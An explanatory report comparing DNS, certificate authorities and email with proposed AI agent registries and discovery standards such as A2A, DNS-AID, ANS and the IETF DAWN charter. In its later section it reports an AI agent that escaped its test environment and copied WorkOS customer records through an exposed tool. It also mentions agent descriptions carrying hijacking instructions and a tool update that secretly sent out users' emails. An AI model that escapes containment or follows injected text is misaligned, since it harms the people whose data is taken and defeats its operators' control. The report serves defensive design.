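# Lessons from DNS, certificate authorities and email spam for AI agent registries

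## Names, certificates, email and agents: the basics

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as calling tools or contacting other services, on behalf of a person or an organisation. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Agents run by different operators increasingly have to find one another and decide whether to do business. Since 2025, companies and researchers have proposed several agent registries for this purpose. These services record agents' names along with their addresses, keys, descriptions or owners.

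Three older systems have done similar work for decades. The domain name system (DNS) gives out names such as example.com and turns them into network addresses. Certificate authorities (CAs) are organisations that sign certificates binding a cryptographic key to a name, which lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site in its address bar. Email lets any server deliver a message to any other, and mail operators have long struggled to limit abuse by strangers. All three systems depend on one party vouching for another with a checkable statement, which usually covers less than people assume. A relying party (a person, browser, mail server or agent) then acts on that statement.

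### The lookup

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the browser needs the site's IP address, the number computers use to reach each other. It sends the name to a resolver, a program that most people get from their internet provider. *Brief Overview of the Root Server System* (Conrad, 2020) describes what happens when the resolver has no stored answer. The resolver sends the name to one of the 13 root services, which twelve organisations run on more than a thousand machines. The root holds only a list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, and the servers responsible for each, so it refers the resolver to the .com servers. The resolver sends the same query to one of those, which refers it to the servers for example.com. One of these returns the address.

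Each reply covers one link in the chain. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the contents of the root and so vouches for who runs .com. VeriSign runs .com as its registry operator, which ICANN's *Registry Operators* defines as the firm that maintains the master database for a whole ending. VeriSign vouches for which servers hold the records of example.com, based on information from the registrar, the firm that sold the name to its owner. The owner vouches for the address. The lookup does not show who the owner is or whether they are honest.

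This arrangement replaced a central registry. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain names*, recalls that a single Network Information Center listed every host in one file, which all the hosts downloaded. With *n* hosts, a file of roughly *n* lines went out *n* times, so the traffic for each new version grew with *n*². Organisations also had to wait for the centre before anyone could see their changes. Under DNS, each organisation kept its own records, and resolvers stored copies for as long as the record's owner chose. These copies could be out of date, but Mockapetris ranked access to information above instant consistency. A resolver that could not get an update would normally keep using the old answer.

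### Keys, signatures and hashes

The rest of the machinery depends on public-key cryptography, in which a program generates two linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Software computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. In practice, nobody can produce a signature that passes without the private key.

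A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-256, for instance, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same result. Signing software usually works on the hash instead of the whole document. For a message *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), and the recipient computes Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns true or false. A matching hash alone shows that two copies are identical, but not who made them.

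DNS operators can use signatures too, through an extension called DNSSEC. The owner of a domain signs its records, each level of the tree authenticates the key of the level below, and a resolver that checks the signatures rejects forged answers. The standard dates from 2005, but Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, report that adoption is still below ten per cent, partly because early adopters gain little until others adopt it too.

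A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed a certain message, but not who that holder is. Certificates exist to identify the holder.

### The certificate

Let's Encrypt is a CA that issues certificates for free. According to its *How It Works*, software on the web server first proves to the CA that it controls the domain, and can then request certificates for it. To test control, the CA usually chooses a value, which the applicant publishes either at a set address on the website or in the domain's DNS records. Housley (2025) notes that a CA also typically requires proof that the applicant holds the private key matching the public key in the request. The CA then signs a certificate containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry date.

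When a browser connects, the server presents this certificate and signs data unique to the connection to prove that it holds the private key. The browser checks that the name matches the address bar, the certificate has not expired, and its signature leads back to a CA on a list built into the browser or operating system. Hundreds of CAs exist worldwide, according to the software magazine Increment, and a browser will generally accept a certificate for any domain from any CA on its list.

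So the browser's maker vouches for the CA, and the CA vouches that whoever holds the key controlled example.com on the day of the check. This check, called domain validation, confirms only that control. Because the CA finds the applicant through DNS, anyone who can change a domain's DNS records can usually obtain a valid certificate for it.

### An email

When alice@example.com writes to bob@example.net, Alice's mail server looks up in DNS which servers accept mail for example.net and connects to one of them. The two servers then follow the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which Jonathan Postel specified in 1982. Alice's server gives its own name, a return address and Bob's address. It then sends the message, which begins with header lines, including the "From" line that Bob will see. Bob's server accepts the message and stores it for him.

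The owner of example.net has vouched for Bob's server through DNS, but nobody has vouched for Alice. In the original protocol, the sending machine filled in the server name, the return address and the "From" line, and the receiving server had no way to verify that the sender was entitled to use them. Anyone with a connected computer could deliver mail in the name of Bob's bank. The return address and the "From" line did not have to match, because the operator of a mailing list wants to receive the failure notices while readers see the original author. About the only thing the receiving server could observe for itself was the IP address at the other end of the connection, and blocklists later relied on it.

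Bucknall and colleagues attribute the weak security of the early internet to its origins as a small, closed network of mostly academic users who trusted one another. Repairs to email began about two decades after SMTP, when domain owners started signing outgoing messages and listing in DNS the servers allowed to send their mail. These measures let a receiving server establish which domain is responsible for a message, though the sender still chooses the domain.

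### Agents, tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an agent uses a tool. The application containing the AI model, called the host, connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools and data. Each server supplies a list of its tools with a description of each. The model picks a tool, the host sends the server a short structured request, and the server returns the result. In one published example, the request calls the tool named "search" with the query "otters". The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits when they announced a new version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the specification, developers should treat a tool's description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce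 that rule.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects, which are an agent card (a machine-readable file listing the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements), a task, the messages about the task, and the artifact the task produces. The client cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant's agent that reads the kitchen's stock list through MCP and negotiates an urgent order with suppliers' agents through A2A. A2A prescribes no global registry, so the restaurant's agent might find those suppliers in a public catalogue, an internal one or a fixed list. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) dates the first stable version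 to March 2026. In August the project joined the foundation, an industry body that also hosts MCP.

### Five questions about one payment

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes anchoring agents' identities in domain names. In its opening example, someone at a company tells the company's payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier. The agent that issued the invoice presents a web address and a valid certificate, and the payment agent must decide whether that agent belongs to the supplier. Suppose the supplier's domain is supplier.example and a thief has registered supplier-payments.example.

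The decision involves five questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Question | What can answer it | What the payment agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the agent? | DNS, an agent card, a registry entry | The network address that goes with a name |
| Who runs it? | A certificate naming a legal organisation, a company register, a contract | The company behind the name |
| Does this message come from it? | The certificate check on the connection, a signature on the invoice | That the holder of the name or key sent the invoice and nobody altered it |
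| What may it do? | Access permissions, spending limits, signed payment mandates | Whether each company has given its agent the power to make this deal |
| Will it behave? | Audits, records of past dealings | How the agent or its operator has acted so far |

The thief can pass these checks. DNS returns the correct address for supplier-payments.example, a CA correctly certifies that the thief controls that domain, and the signature on the invoice passes because the thief made the key. These results are all accurate, but they concern the wrong company. Some certificates name a legal organisation whose existence the CA has checked, but Courtney and colleagues observe that agents' endpoints rarely use them. The payment agent's best evidence may lie outside the protocols, for example in the domain name written into the supply contract. Signing an agent card does not solve the problem either. Ghumare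 explains that the signature protects the card against alteration, but the client still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

Now suppose the message comes from the supplier's real agent, at the real domain, and asks for payment to a new bank account. The agent passes authentication, which proves that a party holds the name or key it claims. But it may lack authorisation, the permission to do a particular thing, if the supplier never allowed it to change bank details. The payment agent also needs authorisation to send the $50,000. In the restaurant example, a payment protocol called AP2 supplies verifiable proof that the buyer authorised the purchase, but delivery of the ingredients still depends on the supplier.

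Courtney and colleagues' design separates identity from conduct. They limit their own protocol to the question "Who are you?" and leave audits to outside firms and transaction-based scores to separate services. The minimum check in the proposal is control of a domain, so at the lowest level a relying party gets a verified domain name but must still establish which company is behind it.

### Where the comparison weakens

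Operators create agents far faster than they created websites. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. The comparison is rough, since the early internet was a closed research network and an MCP server is a tool, not an agent. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) compares about 1.1 billion websites, 193 million of them actively maintained, with a future of trillions of agents. The trillions are a forecast from Project NANDA, which is developing a new registry architecture and has an interest in large numbers. Rapid growth is still hard to dispute, because a program can start an agent in seconds and discard it after one task. Manual checks on each applicant cannot keep up with that pace, and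 an agent that exists for an hour builds up almost no track record.

Frequent changes to agents' records do not by themselves rule out DNS. Mockapetris expected most DNS records to change very slowly but required the system to cope with some that change within seconds or minutes. An operator can also run thousands of agents behind one domain, so not every agent needs its own public name. Raskar and colleagues object that platforms run this way can become bottlenecks and single points of failure.

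An agent's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In a second scenario from Courtney and colleagues, a genuine supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate remains valid and the address still works, but the system is no longer the one that was audited. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar real case involving a tool, an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, which built up trust over 15 versions before a new version secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

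Websites change too, and neither DNS nor domain validation ever covered their content. The problem is worse with agents, because their conduct depends on a model that the operator can replace and on whatever text they read while working. Bucknall and colleagues add that human susceptibility to scams stays fairly stable, whereas agents' weaknesses change within months as developers update the underlying models, sometimes for the better. An audit report or reputation score is therefore of little use to the payment agent unless it is dated and identifies the version of the system it describes.

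## How an agent is found: cards, DNS records and catalogues

Suppose a company's payment agent needs to ask its supplier's billing agent about an invoice. How hard it is to find the billing agent depends on what the payment agent knows at the start. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases. If the payment agent knows the other agent's name, it needs a lookup. If it knows only the organisation behind that agent, it needs a list of the organisation's agents. If it knows only the job it wants done, it needs a search across organisations, and whoever runs the search decides which unfamiliar agents it sees.

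Several designs handle the first two cases by adding something to a domain the operator already owns. Catalogues and indexes can also help with the third.

### A card at a fixed address

In A2A, the protocol for delegating work between agents, the operator writes a file called an agent card and puts it on its web server, usually at the path /.well-known/agent-card.json. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) gives an older path, /.well-known/agent.json, so a client that tries only one of them can miss a card at the other. Because the path is fixed, the client needs only the domain name. The payment agent looks up the address of supplier.example in DNS, connects, checks the certificate and downloads the card. The card lists the login methods the billing agent accepts but does not contain the credentials, which the client has to get some other way.

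This takes two requests, or three if the card points to a different host. The client relies on the DNS operators for the address, on a CA for the certificate and, for the card, on whoever can change files on the supplier's web server. A contractor with access to the website could replace the card. A signature on the card would expose the swap, but only if the payment agent already knew which key to expect.

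### Putting the details in DNS

Mozley and colleagues' design, DNS-AID, moves the first step into DNS. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it, and no working group had adopted it as of June 2026. DNS-AID uses an existing record type called SVCB, short for "service binding". For an agent named billing.supplier.example, the owner publishes one record, which can hold the host that runs the agent, its IP addresses, the protocol it uses, the location of its card and a hash of its capability description. A client that knows the agent's name gets all this from one query. It can send a second query for the certificate fingerprint that the owner publishes in DNS under a standard called DANE. The client then connects and compares the agent's certificate with the fingerprint.

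A client that knows only the supplier's domain needs four DNS queries and a download. It first queries the fixed name _index._agents.supplier.example to learn where the supplier keeps its list of agents, then queries for that host's fingerprint. It downloads the list, picks an agent and makes the two queries for the agent itself. The draft does not define the list's format, so two companies can both follow the draft and still be unable to read each other's lists.

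DNSSEC signatures are optional in DNS-AID unless the owner publishes fingerprints. If there is no fingerprint, the usual policy is to fall back on the ordinary CA check. Mozley and colleagues consider a stricter default unsuitable for the general internet because so few domains use DANE. For most domains, the client therefore trusts the same parties as with an agent card. The hash helps when another firm hosts the capability description, since a client must refuse a description that does not match it. The hash gives less protection in an unsigned record, because an attacker who can forge the record can forge the hash too.

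According to the draft, genuine records can lead to a malicious agent, and the capability description can contain instructions meant to hijack the model that reads it. Clients must treat the records as "a verifiable transport for metadata, not as a trust signal", and get evidence of trustworthiness elsewhere.

In *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*, four Verisign employees (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) argue for putting an agent's details in a single DNS record, because each additional request takes time and can fail, leaving the client with incomplete information. They propose two new record types. AIDISCA holds the protocol, a list of capabilities, the agent's web address and a certificate fingerprint. In the draft's example, an agent at booking._agents.example.com lists "hotel-booking,itinerary" and the address https://example.com/agent. AIINDEX, at _agents.example.com, lists the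 names of the agents the owner wants to advertise.

Here DNSSEC is compulsory, and a client must reject any record that fails the check. This protects better against forgery but excludes the large majority of domains, which do not use DNSSEC. The example record also uses a DANE setting under which the client accepts the listed key without consulting a CA. The client must then trust the operators along one DNS path, which for a .com name include Verisign. These operators already had much of the power to determine which keys a client accepts, because a CA that checks control of a domain also relies on DNS.

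After the draft's single query, a client with no cached IP address for the agent still needs another DNS query, because an AIDISCA record contains a web address but no IP address. AIINDEX contains only names, so a client that cannot guess the right agent from its name has to fetch every candidate's AIDISCA record, although it can send those queries at the same time. New record types also need support from the services where owners edit their DNS records, and Mozley and colleagues expect some of these services to lack support even for SVCB.

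### Whether the record fits

DNS queries and answers normally each travel in a single packet. Operators' guidance from 2020 recommends keeping answers to 1,232 bytes, because networks may split larger ones and lose some of the pieces. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026), Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, the same Verisign team, tested whether their record would fit within this limit.

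The team had few live agents to measure, so it used substitutes. It measured address length using 119,757 distinct web addresses from a public directory of programming interfaces. To study capabilities, it searched the source code of 62,739 entries from a collection of MCP servers for the names of the tools they offer, and found at least one tool in 13,607 of them (21.7 per cent).

The team then added up a fairly large case. At the 90th percentile, an address had 108 bytes, a server offered 19 tools and a tool's name had 26 characters. Multiplying the last two gives 494 characters for the capability list. That is a cautious figure, since the actual 90th percentile for a whole list was 323. The protocol identifier brings the subtotal to 609 bytes, and the full sum is

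609 + 296 (DNSSEC signature) + 35 (certificate fingerprint) + 86 (DNS overhead) = 1,026 bytes.

This fits, with 206 bytes to spare. The result changes with the 99th-percentile capability list, which has 1,918 characters.

| Part of the answer | Published sum (bytes) | With the 99th-percentile list (bytes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web address | 108 | 108 |
| Capability list | 494 | 1,918 |
| Protocol identifier | 7 | 7 |
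| DNSSEC signature | 296 | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 | 35 |
| DNS overhead | 86 | 86 |
| **Total** | **1,026** | **2,450** |

The second total is about twice the target. A newer, shorter type of signature would save 192 bytes, which is not nearly enough. If the other parts stay the same size, the capability list can have at most 700 characters. The 95th-percentile list has 572 and fits, so the list is too long for between one and five per cent of the servers in which the team found tools.

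If an answer is too large for a single packet, the client can repeat the query over TCP, which is slower because it sets up a connection first. The study cites failure rates of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent when answers exceed the target size. An operator with 125 tools could instead publish a few broad labels like "hotel-booking" and let the agent itself provide the full list. Single-packet discovery therefore looks realistic for most agents if operators keep their descriptions short.

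The evidence is still indirect. Tool names in source code may not reliably show what live agents will advertise, and the search could not find tools that a server creates while running. The team measured only size and left speed for later work. The AIDISCA draft also overstates the result when it puts the necessary data at less than half the recommended limit. The 609-byte subtotal is below half, but the whole answer takes up 83 per cent of that limit. Verisign operates .com, so it would benefit if agents needed domain names. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises the same concern about the domain industry in general. The industry's competing proposals also include the Agent Name Service and DNSid.

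### Catalogues and indexes

Operators send their details to one central service, the official MCP Registry. Singh and colleagues describe how it worked in 2025. A publisher logs in through GitHub, a site where developers share code, and uploads a file describing a version of an MCP server. To use a name based on a domain, such as com.microsoft, the publisher must also put a requested value in that domain's DNS records, much as an applicant for a certificate does. The registry thus checks that the publisher controls a GitHub account and, for domain-based names, the domain.

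The registry leaves storing and scanning programs to public software libraries such as npm and PyPI, so a publisher of malicious code can pass the registry's checks as easily as anyone else. Applications download the registry's list from time to time, or use a private copy, and answer their users from the stored list. An agent may therefore look for a tool without contacting the registry, but the list it uses is only as current as the last download.

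AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started, spreads its directory over many machines. A publisher describes an agent's skills in a shared vocabulary, and the hash of that description becomes its permanent name. The machines share a distributed hash table, a lookup table in which each machine holds a part and directs queries about the rest to others. A client that needs a translator looks up the hashes of matching descriptions in the table, then looks up which machines store them. It then downloads the descriptions and filters them itself.

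The client can recompute each hash to detect whether a storage machine has altered a description. A signature made through Sigstore, a public signing service, shows who published the description. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore is partly centralised, and suggest also recording the signatures on a blockchain. These checks don't show that the agent can translate. A dishonest operator could also leave rivals out of a storage machine's answers, which is harder to notice than an altered description.

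Project NANDA's index gives each agent a cryptographic identifier that stays the same when the agent moves to another host. A client looks up the identifier to get the agent's current web address. Separate data, called AgentFacts, contains statements about the agent's capabilities and limits, which third parties can sign. The client trusts the index for the address and the signers for the statements. It still needs DNS to reach the host and a reliable source for the supplier's identifier, since a thief can create an identifier too. Several people behind AGNTCY and NANDA co-wrote Singh and colleagues' survey, so its favourable account of both systems comes partly from their designers.

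Except for the MCP Registry, the table shows how many requests a client makes when it has nothing stored. Each DNS query or download counts as one request, but the final connection to the agent does not count.

| Design | What the client knows | Requests | Whom the client trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Domain | 2, or 3 if the agent is on another host | DNS operators, a CA, whoever controls the web server |
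| DNS-AID | Agent's name | 2, plus any download of the card | DNS operators, and a CA if there is no fingerprint |
| DNS-AID with index | Domain | 5 | The same parties, plus whoever runs the index |
| AIDISCA | Agent's name | 2 | DNS operators, and a CA under some settings |
| AIINDEX and AIDISCA | Domain | 3, plus 1 for each further candidate | The same parties as for AIDISCA |
| MCP Registry | The kind of tool it needs | 0 with a stored list, before any software download | The registry, GitHub, the software library, the application's maker |
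| AGNTCY | A skill | At least 3 | Sigstore, the publisher, the machines that answer |
| NANDA | Agent's identifier | At least 2 | The index, the signers of AgentFacts |

The differences in the number of requests are small, and a DNS query usually takes milliseconds. The last column matters more because, apart from third-party statements in AgentFacts, an agent's own operator supplies the descriptions of what it can do. The thief who registered supplier-payments.example could correctly publish a card, signed DNS records and a registry entry, so the payment agent still has to start from the right name.

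### Agents that live for seconds

Raskar and colleagues think this approach starts from the wrong infrastructure. Some internet providers keep old DNS answers longer than the owner asked, so a change can take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone, while an agent may move to a new host within seconds. Similarly, a CA can issue a certificate in under a minute, but news that a certificate is no longer valid spreads much more slowly. If an agent lends some of its powers to a helper that misbehaves, Raskar and colleagues want those powers withdrawn at once.

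"Upgrade or Switch" compares upgrading DNS and certificates, switching to a new system, and combining the two. It estimates that the upgrade would take 12 to 18 months and the switch three to five years. The upgrade option includes SVCB records with hashes of an agent's capabilities, similar to those DNS-AID later proposed, and a way to push changes to resolvers immediately.

The usual reply is that a DNS name can stay the same while the machines behind it change. The supplier publishes billing.supplier.example and points it at a gateway, a server that passes each request to whichever machine is free. The supplier can then start and stop thousands of agents behind the gateway without changing its DNS records. A helper that exists for ten seconds rarely needs a public name, because the agent that created it already has its address. Agents can also share IP addresses, as websites have long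 done, so a trillion agents would not need the trillion IPv4 addresses that Raskar and colleagues estimate would cost some $400 billion a month to rent.

Raskar and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, objecting that the company hosting the gateway can watch all the traffic, slow it down and control the name. This is a serious problem if the name belongs to the host, but much less so if it belongs to the supplier, who can point it at another host. After a move, the old host should keep running for at least as long as resolvers can keep the old answer, which is an hour in DNS-AID's example records and one minute in Verisign's. The shorter time makes moves faster but causes more queries.

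Speed is a weaker argument than it first appears. Raskar and colleagues say an agent needs 0.25 to 3 seconds to complete an outside task, mostly for running the model and crossing the network, so a DNS lookup of a few milliseconds hardly matters. They also concede that nobody has measured how fast discovery needs to be.

The argument for withdrawing an agent's powers quickly is stronger, but it concerns authorisation. The supplier can immediately block a misbehaving agent at its own gateway, even if old DNS answers are still cached elsewhere. Blocking is harder when the agent holds a certificate or token that outside services accept without checking with the supplier. The DNS designs don't cover agents without a domain, such as one running on someone's phone. For businesses that already have domains, the evidence favours upgrading the existing system.

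### A standard for discovery without trust

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards for DNS and email, took up agent discovery in 2026. The initiative began as "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities" (DAWN), and its early scope was broad. In *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)*, Akhavain, Moussa and King (2026) wanted agents to be able to find other agents, datasets, computing power and tasks that needed doing. They assumed that the parties had established trust before discovery. In their diagram, an agent receives an identity and passes authentication and authorisation before anyone can find it.

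Several participants challenged that assumption at a session in Vienna on 21 July 2026, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Rachid Bouziane wanted to define trust before discovery. Usama Sardar said it made little sense to leave trust out, since some of the agents a client finds across the internet might be malicious. Jonathan Rosenberg called global discovery unsolvable but thought it feasible within a single organisation. Eric Rescorla also considered internet-scale discovery implausible, and thought it far too early to ask whether to use DNS. Steven Mih asked the group to remember the many agents without a domain name. Raskar suggested a hybrid that would let different parties maintain an agent's identity, its description and the machine it runs on.

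Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the session, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could finish something, and he largely got it. The IETF approved a charter on 22 October and shortened the name to "Discovery of Agents With Names". The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covers how a client obtains basic public information about an agent, such as its type, address, protocol and services. It names three settings: a local network, a single organisation, and cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It excludes searching and indexing across the wider internet, ranking agents and matching them to a user's request, identity management, and trust evaluation beyond making sure that the information arrives unaltered. A later charter may cover these subjects.

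The wording became firmer before approval. An August draft covered discovery "between organizations" and required the group only to "consider" protecting information against tampering. Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF steering group, blocked that version. He asked how "between organizations" differed from the whole internet and whether "consider" let the group ignore security. The approved text limits the scope to parties with existing trust relationships and requires protection against tampering. It no longer mentions confidentiality, and it leaves the choice of technology open, with DNS as one option to consider. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, but as of early December DAWN had not produced a standard.

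There are good reasons to leave trust for later. Companies can use a common lookup format with partners they already know, and other IETF groups are working on identity and permissions. Charles Eckel, another member of the steering group, welcomed the exclusions for this reason. A group that had to decide who is trustworthy before agreeing on a record format might never finish.

The risk is that the standard will spread beyond the settings the group designed it for. Email spread well beyond its small early community while its protocol still let anyone write under any name. DAWN starts from a better position because it will protect its information against tampering from the outset. But anyone can read a public DNS record, whether or not they have a relationship with its owner. Mozley and colleagues point out that any organisation could query the agent lists of many domains and build a search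 service from the results. The wide search that the charter excludes could still emerge this way, with each search company deciding for itself which agents to show and whom to believe.

A browser can look up the address of a fraudulent site without harm, but an agent that downloads a stranger's card may pass the text to its model, and the text may contain instructions. Some checking therefore has to happen before the download. The payment agent's software can first compare the domain with the one in the supply contract. After downloading the card, it can extract the address and login method without showing the model the free text.

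## How an agent is tied to an accountable owner

Comparing an agent's domain with the one in a contract works when two companies already know each other, but it does not help a company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems. On 30 October 2026, an employee of WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses, noticed unusually heavy use of the company's customer database. WorkOS traced the queries to an internal account lookup tool that an intruder had used to copy records in bulk. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from its isolated test environment while a security researcher was running it through cybersecurity tests.

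The agent first got into the tool on 25 October. WorkOS had left the tool open to the internet by mistake. The tool accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development and did not limit the number of requests. The agent obtained names, email addresses, phone numbers, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support conversations.

WorkOS closed public access the same day but did not know who was behind the requests. It published a first notice on 2 November. Two days later, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) still listed the incident among a series of hacks. The researcher read the notice, contacted WorkOS and handed over timestamps, request details and other traces, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched with the company's logs. The researcher confirmed deleting the data without sharing it.

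CircleID uses the incident to explain why agents need identities, since nothing showed who was accountable for this one. But the agent got in because the tool accepted a weak credential, and a strong password would have kept it out just as well as a certificate. If the researcher's software had signed every request, WorkOS could have contacted the owner as soon as it noticed the activity, but an agent that escapes its test environment may also escape the software that adds the signatures. Identity schemes work better between agents whose operators want others to recognise them, such as a payment agent and a supplier's billing agent.

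### Registering with the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. Courtney and colleagues describe its second version in an Internet-Draft of April 2026. A registration authority (RA) checks that the operator controls the domain, arranges certificates and records the result in public. Suppose the owner of example.com wants to register version 1.0.0 of an agent at payments.example.com. The draft lists these steps:

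1. The operator's software creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and sends the RA a certificate request, the domain, the version number, a display name and at least one address where the agent can be reached. The operator may add a description of the agent's skills and an identifier for the company.
2. The RA checks control of the domain in the same way as a CA. GoDaddy, the domain seller where ANS originated, runs a live registry that automates this step for its own customers' domains.
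3. The RA obtains two certificates, one from a public CA and one from a private CA. An operator that already has a suitable public certificate can use that one.
4. The RA signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, a public record whose operator cannot secretly change old entries as long as outsiders compare what they see. The record includes the fingerprints of both certificates and the method the RA used to check the domain.
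5. The RA returns the certificates and the text of several DNS records.
6. The operator publishes the DNS records. They show where to find the agent's details and its log entry, and they contain fingerprints of its certificates.

The draft contradicts itself about the order of the last steps. The list puts the log entry before the DNS records, but elsewhere the RA waits to see an outside domain's DNS records before it treats the agent as active. If the log entry comes first, an operator who never publishes the records would leave a permanent entry for an agent that clients cannot find.

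The public CA's certificate covers payments.example.com. Ordinary software accepts it, and it can stay in place when the agent's code changes. The second, the identity certificate, contains the agent's full ANS name, including the version. Industry rules forbid public CAs from putting such names in website certificates, so a private CA has to issue it. Browsers do not trust that CA. The ANS software kit installs the private CA's root certificate on the client, which gives the kit's maintainers some of the power that browser makers have over public CAs.

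When one registered agent calls another, the caller presents its identity certificate and the receiving agent presents its public certificate. A supplier's agent can therefore see which registered version of the payment agent is calling, but the payment agent has to look up the version of the supplier's agent in DNS or the log.

Every change to an agent's code, even a one-line fix, requires a new version number and a new registration. The software kit reduces the work to a single command, and the RA should complete a typical activation within two minutes. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an RA. At that rate, one RA running day and night could keep up with 168,000 agents that each changed once a week. That might be enough for a first public registry, but not for the trillions of agents that Project NANDA forecasts, unless many RAs share the work or most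 agents stay behind gateways.

### What the name contains

The Agent Name Service website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, uses the example ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. The prefix ans:// marks it as an ANS name, just as https:// marks a web address. The version, v1.0.0, always has three numbers, which by convention mark major changes, smaller changes and fixes. The rest, payments.example.com, is the agent's domain name. DNS cannot look up the whole string, so a client removes the prefix and version and looks up the domain name.

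The owner of example.com chose the word "payments" in the agent's name, and nobody checks whether the agent handles payments. The name leads to whoever controls example.com, which could be a bank, a student or a thief, so it doesn't identify a company.

If the operator releases version 1.1.0, the name becomes ans://v1.1.0.payments.example.com. The domain stays the same, so a reputation service can follow it across versions instead of starting again after each update. Both versions can stay active while clients move to the new one.

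The log proves that the operator declared version 1.0.0 and when, but it cannot show which code the server is running. Courtney and colleagues leave this gap for future work, possibly using special hardware that can attest to this.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

A client can check a registered agent at three levels. The level describes the check the client performed, so two clients can check the same agent at different levels, and an agent cannot have a permanent Gold rating.

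| Level | What the client checks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The agent's public certificate | The same assurance a browser gets |
| Silver | Also the certificate's fingerprint in DNS, protected by DNSSEC | Detects a certificate that a CA issued to the wrong party, unless that party also controls the DNS records |
| Gold | Also the agent's entry in the transparency log | Shows that the RA registered the agent with this certificate, and whether it has since revoked the registration |

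Suppose a thief tricks a CA into issuing a certificate for billing.supplier.example. A Bronze client would accept the certificate. A Silver client would compare it with the fingerprint in DNS and reject it. If the thief also changes the fingerprint in DNS, a Gold client may still notice that the certificate does not match the one in the log.

ANS does not require operators to use DNSSEC, but without it their agents cannot reach Silver or Gold as the draft defines them, even if their log entries are in order. The RA warns an operator whose domain lacks DNSSEC, then completes the registration. A client that finds an unsigned fingerprint must ignore it and rely on the certificate alone.

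A client can also lose a level because of a network fault. If it has no stored receipt and cannot reach the log, it falls back to the first two checks and records the downgrade. Someone who blocks its connection to the log can cause the same downgrade. The downgrade may be acceptable for a restaurant booking, but a payment agent sending $50,000 should stop and wait.

The draft's table of operations also mistakenly omits the DNS update needed when an operator renews a certificate. The DNS fingerprint covers the entire certificate, including its expiry date, so it changes with each renewal. An operator who followed the table would leave the old fingerprint in place, and Silver clients would reject a genuine agent.

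### The $50,000 payment at each level

Suppose the thief who owns supplier-payments.example sets up an agent, turns on DNSSEC and registers the agent with an RA under the name ans://v1.0.0.supplier-payments.example. When the thief's agent presents an invoice, the payment agent runs all the checks.

The thief could already pass the ordinary certificate check, which is all that Bronze requires. The Silver check passes because the thief published the right fingerprint in signed DNS records. The Gold check passes because the RA confirmed control of the domain and logged the registration. No one gave false information to the CA, the RA or the log, because none of them checked whether the thief was the supplier.

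If the real supplier has not set up DNSSEC, its agent gets only Bronze. A payment agent that treated Gold as evidence of honesty would then choose the thief's Gold-rated agent over the supplier's.

The payment agent still has to catch the thief by comparing the domain with the supply contract. Once it starts from the right domain, the levels help by making it harder for anyone else to impersonate billing.supplier.example.

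### Identifying the company

A buyer dealing with a supplier for the first time may know the company but not its domain. One possible link is the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for an organisation under the international standard ISO 17442. Financial regulators promoted LEIs after the 2008 crisis to identify the companies behind a trade. Issuers check an organisation's details against sources such as official company registers, and anyone can look up the code in a public database.

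An ANS registration has an optional field for an LEI. A supplier keeps the same LEI if it changes its domain or uses several, so a reputation service could combine the records of all agents registered under that LEI. If the supplier rents its agent from a software platform, the domain belongs to the platform, but the ANS record can name the platform as the provider and identify the supplier by its LEI. To prove the relationship, the supplier can sign a separate statement authorising the platform to register the agent.

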